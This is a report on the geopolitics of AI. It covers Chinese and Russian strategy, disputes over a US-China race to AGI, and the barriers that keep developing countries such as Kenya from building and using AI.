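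Open-weight models are the Chinese instrument that worries Washington most. Chan says Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls this a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world dependent on China, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay about $5 billion to help remove it.

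Chan's explanation is more commercial. Companies short of chips and customers give models away to win users. Both explanations can be true, because Beijing may well support a practice that companies began for their own reasons. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because a network operator depends on its supplier for parts and updates, while a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it if Alibaba disappears. The company would still depend on China for the next version, and it might not notice hidden flaws in the current one.

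China's armed forces are aiming for "intelligentised" warfare, which means using AI throughout reconnaissance, command and weapons. The phrase entered the country's defence white paper in 2019. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle, the P60, that used DeepSeek's model. Such displays don't reveal how well the equipment works, and China hasn't fought a large war since 1979, so its commanders haven't been able to test AI as American commanders did against Iran.

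Sources disagree about how closely China's leading AI companies work with its military. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* maintains that all of China's most advanced developers are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. But the House committee devotes an annex to Zhipu, now Z.ai, and the military's Cyberspace Force, and the Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for aiding military modernisation. The Cairo Review is probably right that these companies earn their money mainly from civilian customers, but its claim is too sweeping, because a general-purpose model can be useful to the military even if its developer doesn't sell to the military.

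Chipmaking is China's main constraint. Its factories can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they use older machines and print each layer in several passes. Each extra pass raises the cost and the risk of spoiling the chip. The five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American controls, and manufacturers aim to raise output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chinese chips took nearly 41% of the home market in 2025, according to figures that Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Nvidia held at least 90% of that market before 2023. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

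### Does Beijing want AGI?

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries, and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". The published documents mostly support Chan. AI Plus sets targets for adoption but not for how capable the best model should be. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the official summary stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

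Chinese companies often talk differently. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said since 2023 that the company exists to pursue AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence, reached through AI that improves itself. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk about AGI but considers them atypical of the industry.

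Official Chinese views are hard to read because a key term is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators usually render as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The same words can mean general-purpose AI, which at that point meant systems like ChatGPT. Some people close to the state clearly mean AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute in Beijing for general AI, proposed in 2023 that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and satellites.

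China's actions are better evidence of its aims than the words it uses. In 2026 the Chinese government left hundreds of thousands of H200 chips in Hong Kong by not approving large imports. If it had expected AGI to arrive within two years and decide the balance of power, it would have taken the chips. China's leaders preferred to protect their own chipmakers, which makes sense if they expect the contest to last ten years or more.

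So Chan's claim is accurate as a description of state policy in 2026, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because the Chinese state has great power over the country's companies. If Alibaba built something like superintelligence, Beijing would have it whether or not state plans had included it. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) suggests that the party might hesitate even then because it sees AGI as a possible source of power outside its control.

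### Russia

Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Its aims are growth, better public services and independence from foreign technology. It treats "strong" AI, roughly AGI, as a difficult problem for long-term research. The strategy aims for AI to have added 11.2 trillion roubles to output by 2030, up from 0.2 trillion by 2022, and for 80% of workers to have AI skills, up from 5%.

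Independence has become the most urgent of these aims. In November 2023 Putin complained that Western models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture, and called a foreign monopoly in Russia unacceptable. Two years later he described home-grown language models as a matter of sovereignty and ordered a national task force to coordinate work on them. Russia already censors its internet, so it has reason to worry about citizens getting answers from ChatGPT.

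Russia's planned spending on AI is small by American or Chinese standards. The strategy expects all Russian organisations to spend a total of 850 billion roubles a year on AI by 2030, roughly $10 billion, or about an eighth of what Microsoft spent in 2025. Spending on the war competes for the same budget. Because private investors are scarce, the state relies on Sber, a bank it controls, to build models and data centres with the bank's own profits. The state also offers research grants and exempts companies that test AI from some rules.

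Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT both work well in Russian, and both draw on Chinese models. In November 2025 Sber published the parameters of a 702-billion-parameter GigaChat model, which it had trained itself using a design close to DeepSeek V3's. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro by further training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but it leaves Russia dependent on a Chinese company as it seeks technological independence from America.

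Chips are the main constraint on Russian AI. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and TSMC stopped making the processors that Russian firms had designed. Russia's factories make chips at about 90 nanometres, which leading manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, said in 2023 that graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, were the hardest hardware to replace.

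Some AI chips still reach Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there in five months, for about $300 million. At eight chips per server, that is about 8,900 AI chips, which is a useful number for one company but only about a ninth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Russia's strategy sets a similarly modest target for its supercomputers, a combined one exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. Meeting it would take about 1,000 H100s if the target refers to the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, or about 15,000 if it refers to the high-precision arithmetic used in science.

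Russia also lost people. In December 2022 its digital minister said about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year.

China is Russia's most obvious source of help. At the start of 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Putin telling the government and Sber to work with China on AI research. Beijing loses nothing by sharing models, because anyone can download them. It has much less reason to share chips, which its own companies are short of, and Chinese banks and suppliers that deal with Sber risk American sanctions. Russia's AI is therefore likely to remain somewhat less advanced than the models China releases for free.

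### What a trailing power can still gain or disrupt

In its war against Ukraine, Russia gets more from cheap narrow AI than it could from a frontier model. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so jamming satellite signals doesn't stop it. Ukrainian analysts said it could also choose its own targets. They found a small Nvidia module inside, of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars, mounted on a Chinese company's circuit board. Export controls can slow the building of a data centre with 100,000 chips, but they can hardly stop pocket-sized parts that are also used in shop robots.

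Ukraine has an interest in describing such weapons as alarming, and there are no public figures for how often the V2U hits its target. But Russia has years of footage from thousands of drone attacks, which developers can use to train the next version. China has no comparable footage from its own forces.

Russian hackers can use other countries' models directly. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that sent plain-language instructions to Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba, and ran the commands it sent back. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group from Russian military intelligence. The model ran on the servers of Hugging Face, an American company, so the attackers needed no Russian AI. The commands were simple ones for copying documents, which any competent hacker could have written.

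Propaganda is another inexpensive use of AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda had published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence what AI models learn and find. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, they repeated the claims a third of the time. In a study published later that year in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, the rate was only 5%. The researchers concluded that chatbots repeat such claims mainly on obscure subjects where better sources are missing. The two tests used different questions, so the real effect probably depends on the subject and is smaller than the first figure suggested.

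Russia can also block a treaty on autonomous weapons by itself, because the Geneva talks work by consensus ("What have governments agreed so far?").

### Five races

The three strategies differ so much that it is hard to say who is winning. In *The Real AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of RAND therefore split the American contest with China into five separate ones.

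| Race | Who leads, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|
| To invent the best AI, up to AGI | The United States, by a fragile lead of months |
| To use AI in national security | Neither clearly, but China can turn commercial technology into weapons more easily |
| To use AI across the economy | The United States in software, China in factories and robots |
| To supply the world's chips, data centres and standards | The United States in rich countries, with China gaining in poorer ones |
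| To the bottom, by neglecting safety | Nobody, because both countries lose if they run it |

The evidence since Kahl and Mitre published this in 2025 supports their view of the first race, where the American lead has shrunk and grown again but never disappeared. It gives less support to their view of the second. American forces used a commercial model in a war within a year, despite the slow purchasing that Kahl and Mitre complained about, and China has yet to show anything similar. China's state-ordered links between companies and the military may be less efficient than they look from Washington.

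The fourth race is hard to score because American companies sell most of the world's AI chips while Chinese models lead in downloads. A Brazilian firm that runs Qwen, a Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre counts for both sides. Kahl later concluded in *The Myth of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, that neither country can achieve true technological dominance.

### Is there a race to AGI?

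The United States and China clearly compete over AI, but people dispute the stronger claim that both are racing to build AGI and that whichever gets there first will permanently dominate the other. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that people and organisations associated with the United States largely made up this story. American company leaders, think tanks and officials said China was racing to AGI for strategic dominance, while Chinese policy showed little sign of it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main worry is that Chinese leaders who hear the story often enough may decide they have to race, which would make it true.

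The Manhattan Project is a warning for the AI race. Scientists urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared Germany would build one, but the project continued even after American investigators in Europe had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near doing so. The Cairo Review describes a more immediate danger with AI. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not.

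Other critics reach similar conclusions. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest isn't a race and wouldn't be worth running if it were, and points to the safety reporting rules that Trump cancelled soon after taking office. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis produced with Austria's defence ministry, also rejects the idea of a race, so the doubts aren't confined to American opponents of Trump.

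Those who favour racing reply that the United States should plan for what China can do. Chinese companies are months behind American ones, and some want superintelligence. Building data centres and training engineers takes years, but Xi could change the official aim quickly. If Washington waited for proof of a change, it might have too little time to respond.

Prasad and Welch add that a race does not need a finishing line. They distinguish definite races, such as a marathon, where only the order at the end matters, from indefinite ones, where a competitor is in danger whenever it falls behind. Their example of an indefinite race is the British and German competition to build battleships before the First World War. AI competition may work in much the same way, but the example is a poor argument for racing. Both countries spent heavily, neither gained a lasting advantage, and the rivalry helped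 to bring them into a war in which submarines mattered more than either navy had expected.

China might also be racing in secret, though Webster, who mentions the possibility, finds little public evidence for it. It would be hard to rule out, because estimates of the number of smuggled chips vary so widely. The difference between Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures is enough chips to fill Huawei's Horinger data centre 16 times. But a secret programme would also need several hundred of the best researchers, and people would probably notice if they no longer published or changed jobs.

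On present evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the Chinese state but too dismissive of the companies. The American government's actions also fit the claim of a race less well than its speeches do. If the administration were convinced that building AGI first would decide the contest, it would not have approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to China, its only serious competitor. The people who most clearly believe in the race are those running AI companies in both countries.

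### Who benefits from the story

American AI companies gain a good deal when officials believe the country is in a race with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists the benefits as government support, protection from regulation and a claim to be too strategically important to fail. It found that people cited the threat from China to argue against a federal privacy law, a set of competition bills in 2022 and a proposed law on AI accountability. OpenAI has since told the government that national security requires letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

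Some of the people making the argument had a financial or career interest in it. Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission, was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, when the commission proposed its Manhattan Project. Helberg also co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, where technology executives meet members of Congress to discuss countering China.

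Profit doesn't fully explain why people promote the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to a group that included Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two research organisations, RAND and Georgetown University's CSET. Both organisations received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the dangers of AI and sells no AI products. Nvidia, which has earned more from AI than any other company, has lost sales because of export controls that the race argument helped to justify. It lobbied against the controls and promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that every country should build its own AI, which would increase Nvidia's chip sales.

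Because companies can benefit from warning about China, their warnings deserve less weight than evidence that rivals or independent testers can check. The same caution applies to Chinese executives, who attract investors and engineers by promising superintelligence. None of this settles whether a race exists, since an argument can be correct even if it benefits the people who make it.

Webster recommends that the United States prepare for a long competition while staying ready to sprint for AGI. A country that commits everything to AGI may have to give up a new fighter aircraft or submarine, while one that dismisses AGI may be unable to catch up. Webster judged in August 2025 that AGI was unlikely soon, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported how much of their research AI was doing, which strengthens the case for being ready. If Beijing begins to sprint, the first sign may be that it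 releases the H200s stored in Hong Kong and sends most of them to one or two laboratories.

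## Why may less developed states be left out?

A country can miss out on general-purpose AI because it can't build frontier models, can't make good use of them, or has no say in the rules. Almost none of the less developed states can build a frontier model. Most can use AI, but their people and firms use it much less than those in rich countries. This low use is likely to hurt them more than being unable to build models, since most of the productivity gain comes from use. Economists at the IMF and the World Bank expect poorer countries to gain from AI, but less than rich countries.

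### The cost of building

Meta used more than 16,000 H100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. In *AI-as-a-Service*, Quach and Huang (2026) estimate that the computing for the final training run cost $50–90 million, compared with more than $350 million for later models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Both are economists at AMRO, which monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea. Their figures exclude failed experiments, salaries and buildings. They also cite a forecast that a single run could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which is about 3% of the Kenyan government's annual spending. Kenya could perhaps pay that once, but the model would be out of date within months and the next one would cost more.

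Data centres cost far more than training runs. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are likely to invest $775 billion in 2026, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The economy of Bangladesh, a country of about 175 million people, produced $458 billion in 2025.

The distribution of compute reflects this spending. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, with China a distant second. Quach and Huang calculate from Epoch AI's data that South-East Asia had 0.2% of the capacity in known clusters of AI chips in mid-2025, though it has more than 8% of the world's people. Among the very largest sites, the American share was 98% in July 2026 and China had the rest. These counts miss unreported clusters and probably understate Malaysia's recent building boom. But researchers at Oxford University also found a concentrated distribution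 in 2025, with data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries.

Private investors are unlikely to close the gap. From 2013 to 2024, they put about $0.8 billion into AI companies in Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country. In 2025, American AI companies raised roughly that much every day.

### Electricity, credit and people

Even a country that could afford a large AI data centre may not have enough electricity to spare for it. The computers at Huawei's Horinger site use more than a third as much power as all of Rwanda's power stations can produce. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, so a government there would have to justify giving a data centre priority.

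Poorer states also pay more to borrow. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found in 2025 that developing regions borrow at two to four times the American rate. Kenya paid just over 10% to borrow dollars in February 2024, while large American technology companies pay about 5%. Higher rates add less to the cost of chips than to the cost of the power stations and grids a country needs before it can use many chips, because loans for chips are repaid sooner. Repaying $1 billion over five years, about the useful life of an AI chip, costs $264 million a year at 10% and $231 million at 5%, a difference of 14%. Over 20 years, the difference is 46%. In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, David Grigorian adds that many governments already owe too much to pay for an AI industry, and often don't measure the full cost of the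 subsidies they offer.

Less developed states can lose the skilled people they educate. MacroPolo, an American research group, traced the careers of leading researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022 and found that only about a fifth of those with a first degree from India still worked there. Indian taxpayers had helped to educate the rest, and other countries now collect most of the tax on their salaries, though emigrants send money home and some return to start companies. If Jeffrey Ding is right that growth depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers, a poor country loses more when the engineers who could install AI in its hospitals leave than when a few star researchers do.

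### Who uses AI

*The Next Great Divergence*, a study by the UN Development Programme, reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But about five in six people live in developing countries, so people in rich countries were about twice as likely to use it.

The poorest countries are far behind in AI use. The World Bank estimates that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income ones and 0.7% in low-income ones. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so roughly one person in 500 there used it. The upper-middle-income figure is low partly because China blocks ChatGPT and its people use Chinese models. UNDP, which counts other AI tools as well as ChatGPT, puts use in many low-income countries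 at close to 5%.

The gap between countries appears smaller among businesses. In a 2026 World Bank survey of registered firms with at least five workers, about a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so a survey of such firms misses many of them.

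In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) measured how widely the benefits spread within each country, using Anthropic's records of model use from January 2025 to February 2026. Their index is close to 1 when nearly all the value of AI use arises in a few professional jobs. It averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries and is near 1 in developing ones. Anthropic's customers include many programmers, so the data may miss a shopkeeper who asks a free Chinese model for advice. Still, the gap between rich and poor countries is large on the same measure. Fan and Nguyen also found that use broadens more slowly where English isn't an official language.

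Some obstacles are more basic than language. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of schools lack regular electricity and two-thirds lack dependable internet. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds can't read a simple text, so they would struggle to use a chatbot even if they had access to one. AI can also give poor advice outside the countries that supplied its data. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on records from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

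### Estimates of the income gap

In the most detailed estimate, *The Global Impact of AI*, IMF economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) assume that a country's productivity gain depends on three things multiplied together: how much of its work AI could affect (exposure), how good its infrastructure, skills and laws are (preparedness), and whether it can get the technology (access).

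Low-income countries score 0.35 for AI preparedness, and the United States scores 0.77. In construction and services, which countries mostly don't trade, this difference alone cuts low-income countries' gain from AI to 45% of the American gain. Their lower exposure to AI in this sector (0.47 against 0.67) cuts it further, to 32%. If export restrictions also halved their access to AI, it would fall to 16%.

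Cerutti and colleagues put these productivity gains into a model of world trade and investment. The table shows how much larger each economy would be after ten years with AI than without it, if every country had full access.

| Economies | If AI raises productivity slowly | If AI raises it quickly |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
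| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, with Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

In the fast case, limited access to chips and data would reduce poorer countries' gains by about one percentage point, and the American gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation would narrow the gap but not close it.

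The IMF estimates date from early 2025, and the productivity gains they assume may be too small for the AI models of late 2026. They probably understate the gap too, because the IMF's economic model leaves out foreign ownership. If an American company owned a data centre in Malaysia, its profits would count as Malaysian.

Poorer countries could lose from AI for a while before they gain from it. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses a model in which better-prepared economies adopt AI first and invest heavily in it. That investment drives up the cost of capital, so developing economies pay more to borrow before they have adopted much AI themselves. The Bank of England suspects this has already begun.

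UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could reverse a long narrowing of the gaps between countries. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for AI, developing economies would still catch up, but more slowly. Potential growth would rise from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing economies would then take about 56 years to double in size relative to advanced ones, compared with about 25 years at the old rates. The averages for developing economies include China and India, so a country like Chad or Malawi could fall behind even while the group as a whole was catching up.

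### Where the money goes

When a Thai company subscribes to an American model, it may become more productive, but part of the gain leaves the country every month in subscription fees. Quach and Huang note that official statistics often don't show these payments separately, so a finance ministry may not know how large they are.

Hosting data centres doesn't keep less developed states from being left out. Companies announced about $286 billion of cross-border investment in AI-related industries in South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea from 2022 to 2025. Factories and data centres accounted for 95% of it, and research and development for less than 1%. The host countries get construction work, land and electricity sales, and some skilled jobs. The highest profit margins are in chips, models and cloud platforms, whose owners are mostly elsewhere.

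Poor countries have often grown by doing work for rich ones at lower wages, and AI threatens some of that work. The Philippines has around 1.8 million people in call centres and other outsourced services. The World Bank cites a large online freelance platform where jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. This figure covers one platform, and other studies have found that AI has no effect or that it makes foreign workers more productive and so more attractive to hire. The risk is greatest for countries that haven't yet built such an industry, because a call centre with experienced staff can move on to harder work, while a new one usually starts with the simple calls that AI now handles.

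Factory automation is a slower threat to less developed states. Suppose a $100,000 machine lasts five years and does the work of two people. It costs $20,000 a year, while two garment workers on Bangladesh's minimum wage cost about $2,700. A factory owner in Dhaka wouldn't save money by buying it, but one in Ohio who pays two workers $70,000 would, and a clothing brand might then make its shirts closer to its American customers. So far, moving production this way has proved difficult. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

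AI could lower the price of what a poor country is relatively good at producing, and a country can stay poor even if it specialises perfectly. The United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* goes too far, however, in arguing that AI is causing the whole system of comparative advantage to collapse. Comparative advantage means being relatively better at some things than at others, so every country that trades has one.

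### Chips and models for chosen partners

Some barriers are political. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have let 18 allies buy American chips freely, none of them less developed states. About 120 other countries would have had a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100 chips over about three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. That limit would have constrained India or the United Arab Emirates but hardly affected Kenya, which could not have paid the roughly $1.5 billion that 50,000 chips cost.

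The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil ("Does an early lead in AI last?"). It also favours its friends through Pax Silica, a group it leads whose members cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. The World Bank finds that the members have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States. Most of the poorest countries have little to offer such a group unless they have minerals.

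Models can be as hard to get as chips. The organisations that Anthropic chose to receive Claude Mythos Preview could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Banks in poorer countries need this help at least as much. In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Banks that were left out still benefit in part, because much of the world's software is shared. When an American company fixes a flaw in Linux, a bank in Dhaka is safer too once it installs the update, but it gets no help with programs its own staff wrote.

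Countries can also lose access to a model. Quach and Huang point out that a provider can raise its price, change its terms, retire it or withdraw from a country. A government can interrupt access too, as Washington did with its temporary export controls on Anthropic's Fable. A country that had built its tax system on Fable would have had to find a replacement quickly.

### Who writes the rules

Less developed states have little influence over these decisions. Malaysia had no vote on the American licensing rule, and no poor country helped to choose who got Mythos. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. The World Bank also finds that developing countries are systematically under-represented in such initiatives outside the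 UN.

China presents itself as the champion of these countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, delegates warned that a fragmented AI world could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich ones, as Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reported. This is a fair warning, but China also gains customers and diplomatic support by voicing it. ("What have governments agreed so far?" covers the UN's own meetings, and "Does leaving most states out make restraint easier or harder?" covers what their absence means for an agreement.)

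### Gains without a frontier model

The World Bank is much more hopeful than UNDP. It argues that poor countries should ignore the race to build frontier models and adapt what already exists. Steam engines took about 80 years to spread from rich countries to poorer ones, electricity about 40, and computers and the internet about 20. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries were producing half of its traffic.

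Poorer countries also have fewer office jobs to lose. The bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. AI could be especially valuable where experts are scarce, such as in a clinic with no eye specialist to read scans. In Bangladesh, AI let clinics screen 40% more patients a day for diabetic eye disease.

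AI can be cheap. In Ghana, pupils used a mathematics tutor called Rori by text message on basic phones for an hour a week. After eight months they had gained nearly a full extra year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. Stanford HAI calculated that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

Open-weight models let poorer states use AI without relying on American companies. In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, its app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025). A country keeps any model it has downloaded, and local engineers can train it further on local languages. Developers in South-East Asia and Latin America have built the regional models SEA-LION and Latam-GPT partly in this way.

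Running a large open-weight model still takes powerful hardware. The parameters of DeepSeek's R1 alone fill about 671 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least nine H100 chips. A university or ministry can rent the chips, but it will then depend on a cloud company. Quach and Huang think this is a better kind of dependence, because the user can move the same model to another cloud.

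Evidence that AI speeds up growth or improves services on a large scale is also hard to find, as the World Bank acknowledges. Successful pilots like Rori may not work as well when a government runs them in thousands of schools with less help from the designers.

Less developed states may also be left out because low productivity tends to persist. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) estimates that a country in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its people have little education and skill, and about 25 years if they have more. Educated countries differ in other ways too, so schooling may not explain the whole difference. Many technologies have reached poor countries without making them much more productive, so the number of people with a chatbot is a poor guide to how much richer a country will become. AI could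 break this pattern by teaching people the skills they lack, but the pattern will continue if AI mainly helps people who already have those skills, as Fan and Nguyen's data suggest it does now.

### Kenya

Kenya is well placed by African standards. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* lists it among six countries that lead the continent in AI and attract a disproportionate share of American and Chinese investment. Kenya's government published a national AI strategy in March 2025, covering infrastructure, data and research. In a survey DataReportal published that year, 42% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over said they had used ChatGPT in the past month, a higher share than in any other country surveyed. Online surveys tend to reach younger and more urban people, so the share among all Kenyans is surely much lower.

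Most of these users rely on free versions. A standard subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is about a tenth of Kenya's output per person (roughly $2,500) and about 0.3% of America's. A Kenyan lawyer can afford it, but most Kenyan farmers can't.

Some of the clearest benefits are in public services, and Kenya has two examples that did not need a Kenyan frontier model. Its courts use AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has made assignments fairer and successful mediation more likely. In a trial at 40 health facilities, mothers who used a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about their health and sought care more often.

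Results in business are less even. Researchers gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI assistant on WhatsApp that advised them on stock, customers and marketing. Only those whose businesses were already doing well benefited, because they were better at choosing which advice to follow. An assistant like this could help the best Kenyan businesses catch up with foreign competitors while leaving weaker ones further behind.

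Kenyans have also helped to build AI but have received little of the money. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, an outsourcing company, $12.50 an hour for workers in Nairobi to label violent and abusive text. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Around the same time, Kenyans who had made a living writing essays for foreign students began losing customers to ChatGPT.

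Kenya's largest plan for computing depends on foreign companies. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion investment that included a data centre at Olkaria, where Kenya produces geothermal power. They proposed to start with 100 megawatts and perhaps expand to 1,000. Kenya's peak electricity demand is about 2,400 megawatts, so the full project would raise it by more than 40%. The government can't easily pay for the extra power stations, because about a third of its revenue already goes to interest on its debt.

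Kenya taxes foreign technology companies about 3% of their digital sales there. Raising the tax would risk a trade dispute, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies in this way.

### India and the United Arab Emirates

India's average income is only slightly higher than Kenya's, but it has more than 25 times as many people, and companies will pay to reach them. In November 2025, OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of its cheaper subscription. Ratna, in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, puts the AI deals announced in New Delhi at more than $250 billion. Companies often announce more than they spend, but even a tenth of that sum would be 25 times the planned investment in Kenya. UNCTAD ranked India 36th of 170 countries in 2024 on an index of readiness for new technologies, well above the rank its income would predict.

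The Indian government has also spent public money on access. Its IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, has gathered more than 38,000 AI chips, which Indian researchers and start-ups can rent for less than a dollar an hour. That isn't enough to compete with OpenAI, but it has helped companies such as Sarvam AI train models for Indian languages. India also offers foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, so it may not collect tax on their profits for a long time. India has more to lose than Kenya from the automation of office work. The World Bank reports that Indian job postings have already fallen in the white-collar occupations most open to automation, especially for beginners.

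The United Arab Emirates' advantages were money and energy rather than people. The Emirati AI company G42 removed Huawei's equipment from its systems to satisfy the US government, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In March 2025, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That May, Trump and the UAE's president announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, twice Kenya's peak demand. In November, the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42.

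Even the UAE has gained less independence than its spending suggests. Reuters reported that under a preliminary deal with the United States for AI chips, only a fifth of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE. The US government can also refuse later export licences. But people in the UAE do benefit from AI, since a larger share of working-age adults use it there than in any other country in Quach and Huang's comparison.

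Kenya can't copy either country, but it has more suppliers to choose from than it did in 2023. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer poorer countries. Microsoft has promised to invest about $50 billion in AI infrastructure across the developing world by 2030. Quach and Huang recommend that neighbouring countries share the cost of compute and keep a backup model that none of them could afford alone. The East African Community, to which Kenya belongs, has more than 300 million people and would be an attractive customer. Its members would first have to agree on a supplier and where to put the chips, and two of them, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, accuse each other of backing armed groups.

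## When is it in a state's own interest to hold back?

It is in a state's interest to hold back when the expected damage from racing is larger than what it could gain by getting ahead, and when it has good reason to think its rival will hold back too. Game theorists have worked out how large the damage would have to be and how much the state would have to trust its rival. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who must estimate them disagree. In September 2026, for example, the heads of leading American AI companies backed a slowdown, and President Trump dismissed the idea.

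### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's care level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team with a care level of 0.7 wins, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

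A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team's score depends on how hostile the teams are. With no hostility, the team values the rival's success as much as its own, while at full hostility it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

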